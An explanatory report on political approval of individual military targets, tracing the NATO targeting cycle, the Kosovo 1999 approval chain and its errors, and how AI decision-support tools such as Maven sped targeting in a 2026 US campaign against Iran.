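# Political approval of individual military targets when AI speeds up targeting

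## How targets are chosen, who may approve them, and what AI has sped up

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to strike, decide who may order each strike, and check the result. Each day, a staff lists proposed targets, such as radars, bridges, headquarters, depots, and sometimes individual people. Someone must approve them before the aircraft or missiles go. The approver may be the general in charge of the campaign, a more junior officer whom the general has given that power, or a civilian. Per-target approval means that a political leader, or an official acting for one, approves or rejects each named target, as when presidents and ministers reviewed bombing targets during NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo. A commander has delegated authority when leaders give him or her permission in advance to approve strikes within stated limits.

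Software has since helped staffs fill the target list faster. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its 2026 campaign against Iran, and American officials partly credit AI tools for the campaign's speed. Whether a leader can still review such a list target by target depends on which steps in the process take the most time, and AI has not shortened every step.

### A fixed target, from discovery to assessment

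NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out a six-phase targeting cycle, and American forces use a similar one. One example of a possible target is a telephone exchange in a provincial city that carries army traffic as well as civilian calls.

Political leaders act before anyone opens a file on the exchange. The North Atlantic Council, in which every NATO member government has a seat, approves broad categories called target sets, which could include enemy military communications. A category that leaders clear as a whole is a preapproved target class. The targeting annex of the operation plan then names who holds target engagement authority, the formal right to order a strike on a given target. It also sets a casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths or injuries above which that person must ask someone higher.

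Analysts find the exchange, add it to a list of candidates, and record what it is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. They then study how it fits into the wider network. If the enemy could reroute army communications within an hour, a strike would achieve little. If not, the analysts look for a component, such as a switching hall or power supply, whose loss would stop the exchange from working.

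The next step is validation. A board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, chaired by the commander or a deputy, asks whether a strike would serve the campaign's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement permit it, and whether the sources behind the file are reliable. Because civilians also use the exchange, it needs more legal review than usual. The building is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action, and even then the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The NATO text tells staffs to presume, when in doubt, that a normally civilian object is not helping the enemy's forces. The United States entered a formal reservation to that sentence, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption, so allies could reach different decisions on the same file when its evidence is weak.

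The exchange goes on the target list once the board has validated it. If someone attaches conditions, it goes instead on the restricted list, which holds valid targets that forces may strike only in a stated way, at a stated time, or with a named authority's consent. A working hospital would go on the no-strike list, which covers places that law or policy puts off limits.

Specialists then choose a weapon and estimate the damage around the building. They can often lower the estimate by changing the weapon, the method or the time of the attack. NATO uses the American estimation method to inform the commander's judgement about proportionality, but not to replace it.

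The commander then decides whether to approve each target. Approved targets go on a prioritised list that has the force of an order, and those within the commander's limits need no further approval. The staff must refer a target to higher authority if the estimate is over the threshold, the building is on the restricted list, or the Council never cleared the category. The file goes through two boards at the alliance's military headquarters to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who can approve the target, refuse it or send it on to the Council. Planners try to identify these cases early and label them sensitive targets, meaning those whose political, legal or human consequences are serious enough to require referral. Each government can also review targets that its own aircraft would hit, and can keep its forces out of a strike it dislikes. The Americans prefer a shorter route for the ordinary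 list, in which the air operations centre drafts it, the joint force commander approves it, and the centre then plans the missions.

During the flight, the crews must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the exchange has no military use or that the civilian harm would be excessive. After a strike, analysts assess the damage and recommend either removing the exchange from the target list or attacking it again.

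All of this is deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that staffs have planned in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or move during operations, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. The questions are the same for the launcher as for the exchange, but the staff may have to identify it, check the law, estimate the damage and rank it in one sitting, while redirecting an aircraft already flying on another mission. Because there is no time then to work out who may approve the strike, planners write a table of time-sensitive targets beforehand and say in the targeting annex who may order strikes on them. NATO accepts that hitting such targets may mean running a higher risk. For air strikes in support of ground troops, the authority can be delegated to a single controller for a single engagement. The staff must still refer the strike if the damage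 estimate is over the threshold, and the launcher may be gone before they get an answer.

### Why a lawful and useful target can still be a political choice

The exchange could pass all of these checks and a government might still not want it destroyed. NATO treats that as a separate matter, allowing political considerations to restrict a target that remains valid. Its targeting guidance may also be tighter than the law for policy reasons, but never looser.

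Escalation is one such reason, since a strike that kills a third country's advisers may bring that country into the war. Allied unity is another, because a government whose public finds a target indefensible may withdraw its aircraft or close its bases. A war can also lose legitimacy at home when voters who accepted strikes on missile sites learn that their forces are now attacking the power grid. Finally, a strike can put the postwar settlement at risk by destroying something the other side will need in peacetime or killing the one official who could have signed a ceasefire.

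Political advisers can join a targeting staff, so commanders have some awareness of the political considerations. But much of the relevant information, such as what an allied prime minister said on the phone last night, will never be in the target's file, so software that works from the file will not have it.

### What Maven does, and which steps it shortens

An AI decision-support system is software that finds targets, ranks them or matches them to weapons, and leaves the order to strike to a person. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes what such systems do, and its description fits the cycle fairly easily.

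While analysts look for targets, Maven takes in satellite images, sensor readings, intelligence reports and social media, and links items that concern the same place. During target development and validation, it gives every headquarters the same current file. When officers rank targets, it can suggest an order of priority and the units best able to strike. Once a human has approved a target, Maven turns the decision into a correctly formatted fire order and sends it straight to the artillery's command system, so nobody has to retype coordinates. After the strike, it helps assess the damage.

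The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 of its people could do targeting work that had needed 2,000 during the 2003 war in Iraq. This often-repeated ratio measures only the labour needed for the Army's artillery and missile fires, not how long anyone takes to decide, and air campaigns are considerably harder to organise. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

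For aircraft, American doctrine still allows 72 hours between the commander's guidance and the start of the flying day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco went through that cycle stage by stage to see where AI could shorten it. Their findings are forecasts, because the full air-planning tool they describe does not exist yet, though parts of it may.

| Stage of the air cycle | Hours before the flying day | What AI could change |
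|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Outside the study |
| Developing and nominating targets | 60 to 36 | One live file replaces spreadsheets and slides; much faster |
| Choosing weapons, planning each mission | 48 to 18, together with the next stage | Quicker access to information; experienced planners still do the work |
| Allocating aircraft, crews and tankers | 48 to 18, together with the stage above | A draft in minutes and a reviewed plan in a few hours, against 12 to 18 hours |
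| Writing and sending the orders | 18 to 12 | Close to push-button, plus checking time |
| Flying the missions | 0, for 24 hours | Outside the study |
| Assessing the damage | During and after | Maven already helps; language models could speed it further |

Nearly all the time saved comes from faster collecting, matching, scheduling and formatting. Some of this should also make strikes safer. When headquarters keep separate copies of a spreadsheet, one may still be using an old version after new information has moved a building from the target list to the no-strike list. A single live file prevents mistaken strikes of that kind.

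Judging whether the likely deaths are too many to justify striking a telephone exchange, or how an ally will react, is different from the work AI has sped up. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that AI does not ease every part of a decision equally, and that leaders impressed by the fast parts may underestimate the people and time that judgement needs. A two-hour review is a small part of a 72-hour cycle, but if the cycle is cut to 12 hours, the review takes up a sixth of it and somebody will ask whether it can be dropped.

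### Days, minutes and seconds

Whoever approves a planned target has days to do so. The 72-hour timetable dates from the Vietnam War and has survived because the planning is so intricate. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day, and a late addition pulls aircraft off other missions and disrupts arrangements throughout the plan. *Beyond Targeting* reports, from one co-author's first-hand observation, that General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit targets his staff already had on file. This slow timetable leaves time for political review. If a minister receives the target names early enough, the review need not delay a single aircraft. A shorter timetable would leave less time for review unless someone deliberately reserved it.

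Fleeting targets leave only minutes to act, or with luck an hour or two. For a long time, air forces could strike few of them because they kept only a few aircraft on alert for targets that turned up during the day. A duty officer can handle a small number of hard cases, and perhaps telephone a minister about them, but can't do this for a large number, at least not one call at a time.

Missile defence works in seconds. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which the United States fielded in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators decide to switch that mode on. Nobody has proposed that a head of government approve each interceptor, and the same would be true of any weapon that finds its own targets and fires at once. In Schogol (2026), *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the retired American general Ross Coffman described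 a weapon that fires when a sensor detects movement, and said that America's adversaries were developing it. Leaders can still set an autonomy envelope for such machines, which limits the target type, area, time and number within which a machine may select and strike without further approval.

Maven does not belong in this last group. David Deptula, the principal planner of the 1991 air attacks on Iraq, told Schogol that the distinction to watch is between AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it. American commanders say their own systems support it. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) covers a video in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the Iran campaign, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He also said that AI tools can cut processes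 that take hours or even days to seconds, but he did not specify the processes or name the tools. Press reports have named Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude. Judging by the table above, he more likely meant searches through data than approvals, but his wording could cover either.

### The pace of the 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign with Israel against Iran, early on 28 February 2026, Washington time. At a briefing on 2 March, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" assault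 on Iraq in 2003.

The second day seems to have been much lighter, as a CENTCOM fact sheet put the total for the first 48 hours at just over 1,250 targets (WDEF, *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*). The pace then picked up again. The total passed 2,000 by 5 March and 5,500 by 11 March, or nearly 600 targets a day over those six days. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gave about 6,000 for the first 13 days, and the editions of 28 March and 6 April gave more than 11,000 and more than 13,000. After the ceasefire of 7 April, Caine still put the total for all 38 days at "more than 13,000", including 4,000 dynamic targets that appeared once aircraft were already in the air (Lopez, 2026, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*, for the Pentagon's news service).

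These official figures are rounded and imprecise. American forces struck some 800 targets on the night of 7 April, yet the announced total was the same before and after. Officials and reporters also use "strikes" and "targets" interchangeably, though the two can differ. The 38 days cover only part of the war, and the Department of War Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) found hostilities continuing at the end of June. A count of targets doesn't measure success or harm to civilians, such as the harm from the strike on a school in Minab. Defense One's *Hegseth declares ‘decisive military victory’ in Iran* (2026) noted that Iran could still fire on ships in the Strait of Hormuz after American forces had struck 13,000 targets.

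It is harder to say how much of the pace was due to AI. In a sworn declaration that Schogol confirmed as authentic, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. Stanley later told a conference that Maven had helped to strike the full 13,000, as Harper reported. Stanley is the official responsible for the technology, and neither statement includes a comparison with what the same force would have managed without it. The size of the force also helped, with more than 100 aircraft taking off in the first wave and ships and ground launchers firing alongside them.

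Preparation also contributed to the pace of the strikes. At the 2 March briefing, Caine said the opening strikes followed "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning" against that particular set of targets, and that the first salvos had hit hundreds of preplanned ones. On 24 April, in the U.S. Department of War's *Eyes, Ears of Joint Force* (2026), he credited intelligence work that had gone on for days, months and in many cases years. The speed of striking therefore doesn't show how quickly targets were chosen, since a force can fire at 1,000 targets in a day after its staff spent a year choosing them.

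A political leader who spent five minutes approving each of a thousand targets would need about 83 hours, or two working weeks. The leader could do this over the months before an attack, but not on the day itself. It is not public whether anyone in Washington did anything like this. The presidential decision that Caine described was a single order on 27 February approving the whole operation.

Once the war was under way, the campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, and reviewing each for five minutes would have taken more than 28 hours a day. Leaders could still have cleared many of the 9,000 or so planned targets ahead of time. The 4,000 dynamic targets came at over 100 a day. Some may already have been on file, but nobody could have known in January where a particular launcher would be on a particular afternoon in March.

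## How political approval worked in Kosovo

NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo covered about 2,000 targets in 78 days, or about 26 a day, compared with about 340 a day in the Iran campaign. Political leaders reserved only some of the targeting decisions for themselves, but the review still fell behind.

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, stop his forces' violence against the ethnic Albanian majority in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. All nineteen NATO governments had to agree to the bombing, and several were nervous. *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), an audit by the US Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), describes one ally with historic and religious ties to the Serbs, another that feared Yugoslav reprisals against a minority related to its own people, and a coalition government in which one part wanted the bombing to stop. The Americans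 were divided too. The Senate voted 58 to 41 for air strikes the day before they began, and a month later the House split 213 to 213. The allies expected Milosevic to give in within days.

### The route from a file to a strike

Before the war the governments cleared about 50 targets, most of them air defences and none in central Belgrade, and expected the aircraft to get through the list in two days. It took three nights, according to *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth 2001), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force. When Milosevic held out, the staffs had to find more targets quickly. Many of the remaining ones were factories, bridges and power stations, and governments worried more about bombing these than they had about bombing radars. NATO had no smooth routine for developing and reviewing targets until late April, a month into the war.

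For each new fixed target, meaning one that doesn't move, analysts at a joint intelligence centre in England first gathered satellite and drone pictures. Planners at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and at US European Command in Germany then built a file and estimated the likely damage, and lawyers checked the file. A targeting board passed it to Admiral James Ellis, who commanded the American task force, and Ellis sent it with his recommendation to General Wesley Clark. Clark, who was both NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe and the head of US European Command, reviewed each target personally.

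*Legal and Ethical Lessons of NATO's Kosovo Campaign* (Wall, 2002) collects talks by several people who worked on the American side of this review. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Tony Montgomery, a lawyer at European Command, recalled that specialists at first sent each file around by email and fax, and every correction could send it back to an earlier desk. The command then moved the work to nightly online meetings where everyone looked at the same target on screen, and a week's work could fit into one night. These meetings were a small forerunner of Maven. They sped up the staff's work, but the file still had to go up for approval at the end of the night.

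Estimating the damage took up much of each meeting. Planners drew a line 1,500 feet outside the target's edge, and if nothing civilian stood within it, they ended the estimate there. Otherwise, they applied the blast data for a particular bomb, then that bomb's accuracy record, and finally a computer simulation. Leaders approved a target based on one of these estimates, so changing the bomb could invalidate the approval. Montgomery's colleagues therefore compared the strikes planned for the next two days with the approved list, line by line. Usually everything matched, but sometimes they found a target that nobody at the right level had approved.

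European Command could approve most ordinary military targets itself. According to Harvey Dalton's account in Wall's volume, the Pentagon wanted to review proposed strikes on arms factories, power grids, some other infrastructure and anything in Belgrade, as well as any strike likely to cause heavy damage to civilians or their property. The Joint Staff made its own assessment of each target, rated the expected damage high, medium or low, and prepared slides for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the defense secretary and, where necessary, the president. Bill Clinton received perhaps ten targets every four or five days, and could approve, refuse or hold them, or ask for more information.

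At that rate Clinton would have seen between 156 and 195 targets over the whole war. This fits the account of James Baker, then legal adviser to the National Security Council, who said that he and the national security adviser reviewed 200 to 300 of the 2,000 targets and that Clinton saw fewer. Clinton approved the sensitive targets individually and agreed to broad categories for the rest, contrary to the popular picture of a president choosing every target.

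Approval for mobile targets took a much shorter route, ending with Lieutenant General Michael Short of the US Air Force, who ran the air campaign. In *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, Short recalled that he could attack tanks and armoured vehicles whenever he thought it appropriate, but that he never did. He wanted to put pressure on the leadership in Belgrade instead. According to Montgomery, however, the question of whether to bomb houses that supposedly had tanks inside went to higher levels.

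### Which bodies approved individual targets

Accounts differ on who in the alliance reviewed individual targets. Short said that leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved individual fixed targets. GAO also lists the North Atlantic Council as a reviewer. In Lambeth's account, the Council dealt only with phases of the campaign and categories of targets, and only three governments reviewed individual targets.

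Lambeth gives the most detailed account. On 30 January 1999 the Council authorised NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, to begin the first phase once diplomacy had failed. That phase covered air defences and some command posts. On 27 March the Council approved a second phase with a wider range of military targets. It never formally approved the third, which covered military targets throughout Yugoslavia, but from 30 March everyone proceeded as though it had. The United States, Britain and France each demanded the right to review any target that was politically significant or close to civilians, and France also insisted on reviewing targets in Montenegro, the smaller of Yugoslavia's two republics. The other sixteen governments voted only on new categories of target.

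Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish vetoing a target from refusing to bomb it. Every day Short sent out an order that assigned targets to aircraft from different countries, and those countries asked their capitals whether to accept. If a capital refused early enough, he reassigned the target. If the refusal came when the aircraft were already flying, he cancelled the strike. To Short, Rome's refusal to risk Italian aircraft may have looked much like a veto, which would explain why his list of capitals is longer than Lambeth's. Montgomery's account is close to Lambeth's. As far as he knew, everything that aircraft struck had some form of NATO approval, but this did not mean that nineteen countries had met to discuss each target.

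Lambeth's division may be slightly too simple. In late April 1999 British officials wanted a "war cabinet" of the five or six largest allies to take the critical decisions. They also wanted to remove all "blockages to targets" or blame whoever was responsible for them. Declassified UK's *Tony Blair's lawyer had 'serious doubt' over bombing Serb TV studio* (2024), which reported the plan from newly released government files, lists Portugal, Canada and Greece among the hesitant members. British officials would hardly have needed such a plan if only the American, British and French governments could cause delays. Probably those three governments had a recognised right of review, and others could cause delay by objecting.

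The British government described the process more simply in public. Lord Gilbert, a minister, told the House of Lords in June 1999 that throughout the war Clark had selected targets and weapons under authority delegated by the Council, while each country had made sure that its own attacks were lawful (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1999). This is compatible with Lambeth's account of the Council, but it leaves out the governments that were checking Clark's selections.

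### The British check was ministerial

Short also said that the British parliament had to approve targets for the American B-52s and B-1s at Fairford and the F-15Es at Lakenheath. Hansard (1999) records that on the first evening of the war, the government told the House of Commons that seven B-52s from Fairford had already attacked Yugoslavia.

According to British accounts, ministers and their officials approved targets. The Independent's *War in the Balkans* reported that George Robertson, the defence secretary, said he would "pore over" targets with Tony Blair, the prime minister, and John Morris, the attorney general, before they authorised anything. Sometimes an adviser's approval was enough. *KOSOVO AT 25* (Miller, 2024) describes a released memo in which John Sawers, Blair's foreign affairs adviser, cleared guided bombs for four points on the airfield at Podgorica, the Montenegrin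 capital. The memo described the risk of casualties as low. The bombing on 29 April killed a 61-year-old woman on her way to a shelter.

By then, Sawers was also predicting the prime minister's answer for a whole class of targets, advising planners to assume that Blair was "almost certain to agree" where expected property damage was high but expected civilian casualties were low.

So Short very likely said "parliament" when he meant the government. Robertson spoke of checking operations by British and other allied forces, so a British check on American aircraft at British bases is plausible. But only Short claims that every one of their targets needed it.

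It is uncertain how closely the three men examined anything. According to Declassified UK, Morris later wrote that he never had a personal meeting with Blair during his involvement with Kosovo. On 23 April, hours after NATO bombed the Serbian state television building and killed 16 media workers, he sent Blair a secret memo that seriously questioned whether NATO could lawfully attack media, political or economic targets at all. It isn't clear that Britain took part in that strike, but Morris thought the government was answerable for attacks the alliance made in its name.

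### What referral cost in time

The best figures on referrals are in GAO's audit, which took them partly from a study by the Center for Naval Analyses. Of the 778 fixed targets that the commanding general had approved, 495 (64 percent) also needed approval from someone above him. This often added two weeks. When the war ended, more than 150 targets were still awaiting approval.

"Someone above him" covers everyone from Pentagon staff to heads of government, so the 64 percent doesn't measure how many targets politicians personally decided. Baker remembered Clinton's reviews as crisp. Clinton would hear a description, look at the material and occasionally ask a question, and legal review at the White House missed only one deadline in the entire war. Baker was defending a process he had helped to run, but if he is roughly right, most of the two-week delay came from the number of layers of approval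 and the need to consult allies, rather than from politicians' deliberation.

Later in the war, the commanding general gained authority to approve fixed targets if strikes on them were expected to cause fewer than 20 civilian casualties. GAO notes that even at the end of the war, this authority covered only military targets with low expected damage.

Officers complained almost as much about the irregular timing of approvals as about the delay. To stop production at an oil refinery, planners submitted several targets together. Leaders approved only some of them, and bombing those did not totally disable the refinery. Someone reviewing each target separately might reasonably have refused the ones nearest to houses, for example, without realising that the remaining strikes would then achieve much less. Short would have preferred leaders to approve whole target sets and let him choose which targets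 within them to strike.

Leaders also withdrew some approvals because they worried about civilian harm, cancelling missions at the last minute or when the aircraft were already on their way. Even Clark, who was near the top of this system, had to lobby for approvals. Lambeth quotes him describing his calls to Solana as a strike approached: "You've got to help me with target 183. I need 183."

### What the reviewers caught and what they missed

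Staff and legal reviewers rejected some targets that plainly had no military value, such as the two-lane wooden bridges across drainage ditches that Dalton remembered. Catching such targets doesn't require presidential review.

Approval at the highest level did not prevent one of the war's worst accidents. On 12 April an aircraft attacked a railway bridge near Leskovac, in southern Serbia. The American president and defense secretary had approved the target, and the North Atlantic Council had approved it "in general", as Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski put it in Wall's volume. The first bomb hit a train that had come into view just before impact. The pilot circled and dropped a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train too. Fifteen civilians died. Cebrowski's explanation is that the pilot assumed the approval had already allowed for civilians being on the bridge. The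 reviewers had weighed that risk, but only in general, without knowing about this train.

On a Saturday afternoon, about the fiftieth day of the war by Short's recollection, two F-16s brought down another bridge, outside the city of Nis. It was market day, and around twenty civilians were on or near the bridge. Milosevic had the bodies laid out in the street for the press. NATO's top leadership then told Short to bomb bridges only between ten at night and three in the morning, and never on weekends, holidays or market days. Short objected that Milosevic would work out the pattern within about 48 hours, and would then need to defend his bridges for only five hours a night. He estimated that the rule made the danger to his crews three to five times greater. He lost no pilots in the war, but his point about predictability is a good one. The rule was a different kind of political control from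 the review of single targets, because leaders reacted to one bad strike by limiting how and when forces could attack every target of that type.

French refusals to approve targets annoyed Short more than anything else about the alliance. He said that France could keep everyone's aircraft away from targets, including one that airmen called the "Rock-and-roll Bridge". He complained, without naming the country, that a nation providing less than a tenth of the effort could tell the United States what not to bomb. The French defence ministry, in its report on the war, objected that American bombers had flown raids outside NATO's chain of command. The Americans did plan their stealth aircraft and cruise missile strikes separately, and allied controllers were sometimes surprised to see American aircraft appear on their screens. But Montgomery knew of no target that the United States had struck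 without some NATO approval.

Reviewers approved the target that led to the most damaging mistake of the war. On the night of 7 May an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and wounding twenty, according to ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats. The CIA had proposed the target several weeks earlier, and senior American military and NATO planners had reviewed and approved it as a Yugoslav military supply facility, officials said in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA ‘Nominated’ Target NATO Mistakenly Hit*. The intended target was the Federal Directorate of Procurement and Supply, at Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but somebody at the CIA had picked out the wrong building on the map, the military analyst William Arkin wrote in Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000). Short had believed his crews were bombing a Serbian logistics headquarters, and learned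 in the early hours that they had not.

The later checks failed because they drew on the same faulty information. The main map dated from 1997. Intelligence officials told reporters, in the briefing reproduced in USINFO's *TRANSCRIPT*, that it showed an unidentified building at the target's location and put the embassy at its former address in the old city. The databases were also out of date. Since the target was in Belgrade, the file should also have gone through the Pentagon. But officials asked to approve a strike on an arms-supply headquarters could sensibly say yes, and another approval would not have revealed that the building was an embassy.

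Some people never accepted that the embassy bombing was a mistake. FAIR's *New York Times reports on embassy bombing investigation* describes reports in the Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken, which quoted NATO military sources as saying that the Americans hit the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav army radio signals. The official account is better supported, including by CIA director George Tenet's testimony that his agency had identified the wrong coordinates.

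Baker suggested only one improvement to the process, which was that targets proposed in Washington should go through every step required of targets from the military staff, whatever the rank of the official proposing them. He had heard of officials pushing favourite targets towards the president's briefing, but he did not connect this with the bombing of the Chinese embassy.

Mistakes also happened in strikes whose approval had been delegated. Early in the war, a pilot mistook a line of tractors pulling wagons for a military convoy and bombed it. Short had to watch the tape five times before he could see that the vehicles were tractors. No minister had reviewed the target, and a minister's review probably could not have prevented the mistake.

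### Whether the review lengthened the war

Senior American officials told GAO that the war had lasted two to three times longer than a properly run campaign, which by that estimate would have taken 26 to 39 days. They reasoned that the slow start gave Yugoslav forces time to adjust and may have led Milosevic to think that NATO wasn't serious. Some also thought a heavy opening attack would have left Yugoslavia with less damage overall, because NATO would not have gone on to bomb so many minor targets.

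These opinions came from people who had wanted a different campaign, and they were judging much more than the approval of targets. Target review was one of seven departures from American doctrine that GAO had identified. The others included vague objectives, a task force without the right staff, and the decision to rule out ground troops. Nobody separated the effect of target review from the effects of the other six. The weather also slowed the bombing, and was one of the reasons that up to half of the first week's proposed strikes did not go ahead.

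The generals also disagreed among themselves. Clark's first priority was the Yugoslav army in Kosovo, and he sometimes even chose the weapon for a particular target. Short thought bombing scattered and hidden troops was a waste, and wanted to hit power plants and ministries around Belgrade. Clark won, and Lambeth finds that hunting those troops took up most of the ground-attack flights and achieved little. Because the troops were mobile targets, politicians did not have to approve each one. If politicians had approved more targets in Belgrade, some aircraft might have been drawn away from Kosovo, but Clark would still have been in command.

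It is also uncertain why Milosevic gave in when he did. Lambeth thinks the bombing mattered most, but he lists other pressures. Russia had withdrawn its support, a UN tribunal had indicted Milosevic as a war criminal, his business allies were losing their property, and a ground invasion was starting to look possible. Most of these pressures came late in the war, and bombing central Belgrade in March might not have brought the indictment or the break with Moscow any sooner.

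Baker and others drew the opposite lesson, that review was worth its drawbacks because it kept the alliance together. When an ally objected to a target, the objection often reached Clinton, who needed to know the planned targets to answer it. A single strike might lead to the fall of a government or the closure of a runway that NATO needed. GAO reported the officers' complaints at length but agreed that the allies had stayed united "perhaps because of" the departures from doctrine. Some senior officials doubted that the war would have started if the allies had known it would take nearly three months.

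The evidence for this view is about as weak. No ally withdrew, but NATO never tried running the war without the review, so we can't tell whether any would have withdrawn without it. The allies also had other reasons to stay in, above all the mass expulsion of Kosovo's Albanians, which Lambeth believes made NATO determined to win at any cost. If he is also right that sixteen of the nineteen governments voted only on categories of targets, then approving individual targets can't have directly kept those sixteen in. It could have reassured them indirectly, if they trusted the American, British and French governments to stop strikes that their own voters would not have forgiven.

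## The case for leaders approving individual targets

People who defend political review of targets usually argue that a detail that looks purely military can have large political consequences, so leaders must be free to look into any such detail. This claim is much older than Kosovo. Eliot Cohen, an American professor of strategic studies, gave it its best-known form in his 2002 book *Supreme Command*. In *Supreme Command in the 21st Century* (2002), an article drawn from the book, he argued that the most successful leaders of democracies at war, such as Lincoln and Churchill, constantly questioned and nagged their generals, and often infuriated them. Cohen was arguing against what he calls the "normal theory", in which politicians set the objectives, supply the money and troops, choose a general, and then keep out of the way unless the general fails.

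Cohen calls this relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the politician has the last word. Churchill's rule was that "it is always right to probe". But the leaders Cohen admires seldom gave their generals direct orders or overruled them, and he describes their meddling as selective. His argument therefore supports a leader's right to examine any target, but doesn't show that a leader must approve every one.

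### Political meaning in a single target

Some of Cohen's examples are very small decisions. Churchill had to consider whether Atlantic convoys should sail two knots faster, which would make the ships in them safer but leave slower ships behind at greater risk. In an interview with PBS NewsHour, Cohen described a dispute over "Window", the strips that British bombers could drop to confuse German radar. The bomber commanders wanted to use it to save their crews, but the officers defending Britain feared that the Germans would copy it and bomb British cities. Both concerns were valid, and somebody had to choose which lives to put at risk, so the question went to the prime minister.

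A Hoover Institution essay by someone who flew in the Kosovo campaign applies similar reasoning to bombing. It defends the arguments over which targets to hit, in what order, and with what political effect, and concludes, "That is the way it should be." Its best evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, which many American officers remember as the war that politicians left alone. Hours after the bombing began, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel. President George H. W. Bush wanted to keep Israel out of the war, so Washington ordered a relentless hunt for the launchers. The number of aircraft assigned to it eventually tripled from 24. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the war, privately worried that the hunt would interfere with his main campaign. The launchers in the western desert had little military value but great political importance, so a ranking based only on military value would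 have put them too low.

On 13 February 1991, two American aircraft struck the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which analysts believed the Iraqi secret police were using. The strike killed about 204 civilians sheltering there. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had to defend the choice of target to President Bush, and from then on he reviewed every mission proposed against Baghdad. General Schwarzkopf made his planners justify each one, at first orally and then in writing. American aircraft struck five targets in the city in the remaining two weeks of the war, down from 25 in the previous two weeks. The reviewers were generals, but they were plainly reacting to political alarm. Approval of a category such as command bunkers would have covered Al Firdos and the rest of its network without showing anyone how a strike on that bunker in that city might look.

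A minister's review probably wouldn't have saved the people in the bunker. If the analysts didn't know that civilians were sleeping there, the minister wouldn't have known either. The argument for review is stronger when leaders have relevant information that the staff lack, such as a private warning from Israel.

The other argument for leaders approving targets is that they will have to answer for the results anyway. Cohen writes that military planners who decide what losses the public will bear are making choices for which they are neither particularly qualified nor ultimately responsible. Approving each target also creates a record that a named person saw the file on a specific building and approved it on a specific date, so a parliament or an inquiry can ask that person why. A leader who approved only "military communications" as a category can truthfully say that he had never heard of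 the telephone exchange that was hit. The record is less useful if a dozen people signed it, since each could have assumed that the others had checked the target.

### What a leader without military training can contribute

Most presidents and ministers know little about weapons or intelligence, so officers reasonably ask what these leaders can add to a target file. In the PBS interview, Cohen replies that Lincoln's only military experience was about a month in an Indian campaign, where he saw no combat, but that he was good at asking what the army was trying to do and how it would do it. Cohen thinks an average politician can ask the same things.

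Cohen also describes how Churchill reacted to the gloomy results of a 1941 exercise that simulated a German invasion of Britain. Churchill asked how many ships and aircraft the staff had given the imaginary Germans, and where their fuel had come from. His cabinet was about to decide whether it could spare tanks for North Africa, and the answer depended on whether those assumptions were sound. A minister reviewing a target can similarly ask how old the photograph is, or what happens to the water supply if the power station is destroyed, without knowing which bomb to use. According to a review of his book in the Claremont Review of Books, Cohen concedes that it is almost always foolish for a politician to try to dictate military action.

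A harder objection comes from Cohen's own account of Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, selected bombing targets in North Vietnam but never questioned the assumptions behind the ground war in the South, and they left an unimpressive general in command there for four years. Leaders can spend their time on targets and feel in control of the war without ever asking whether it is working. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, sees a similar problem in the Iran war. He argues in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

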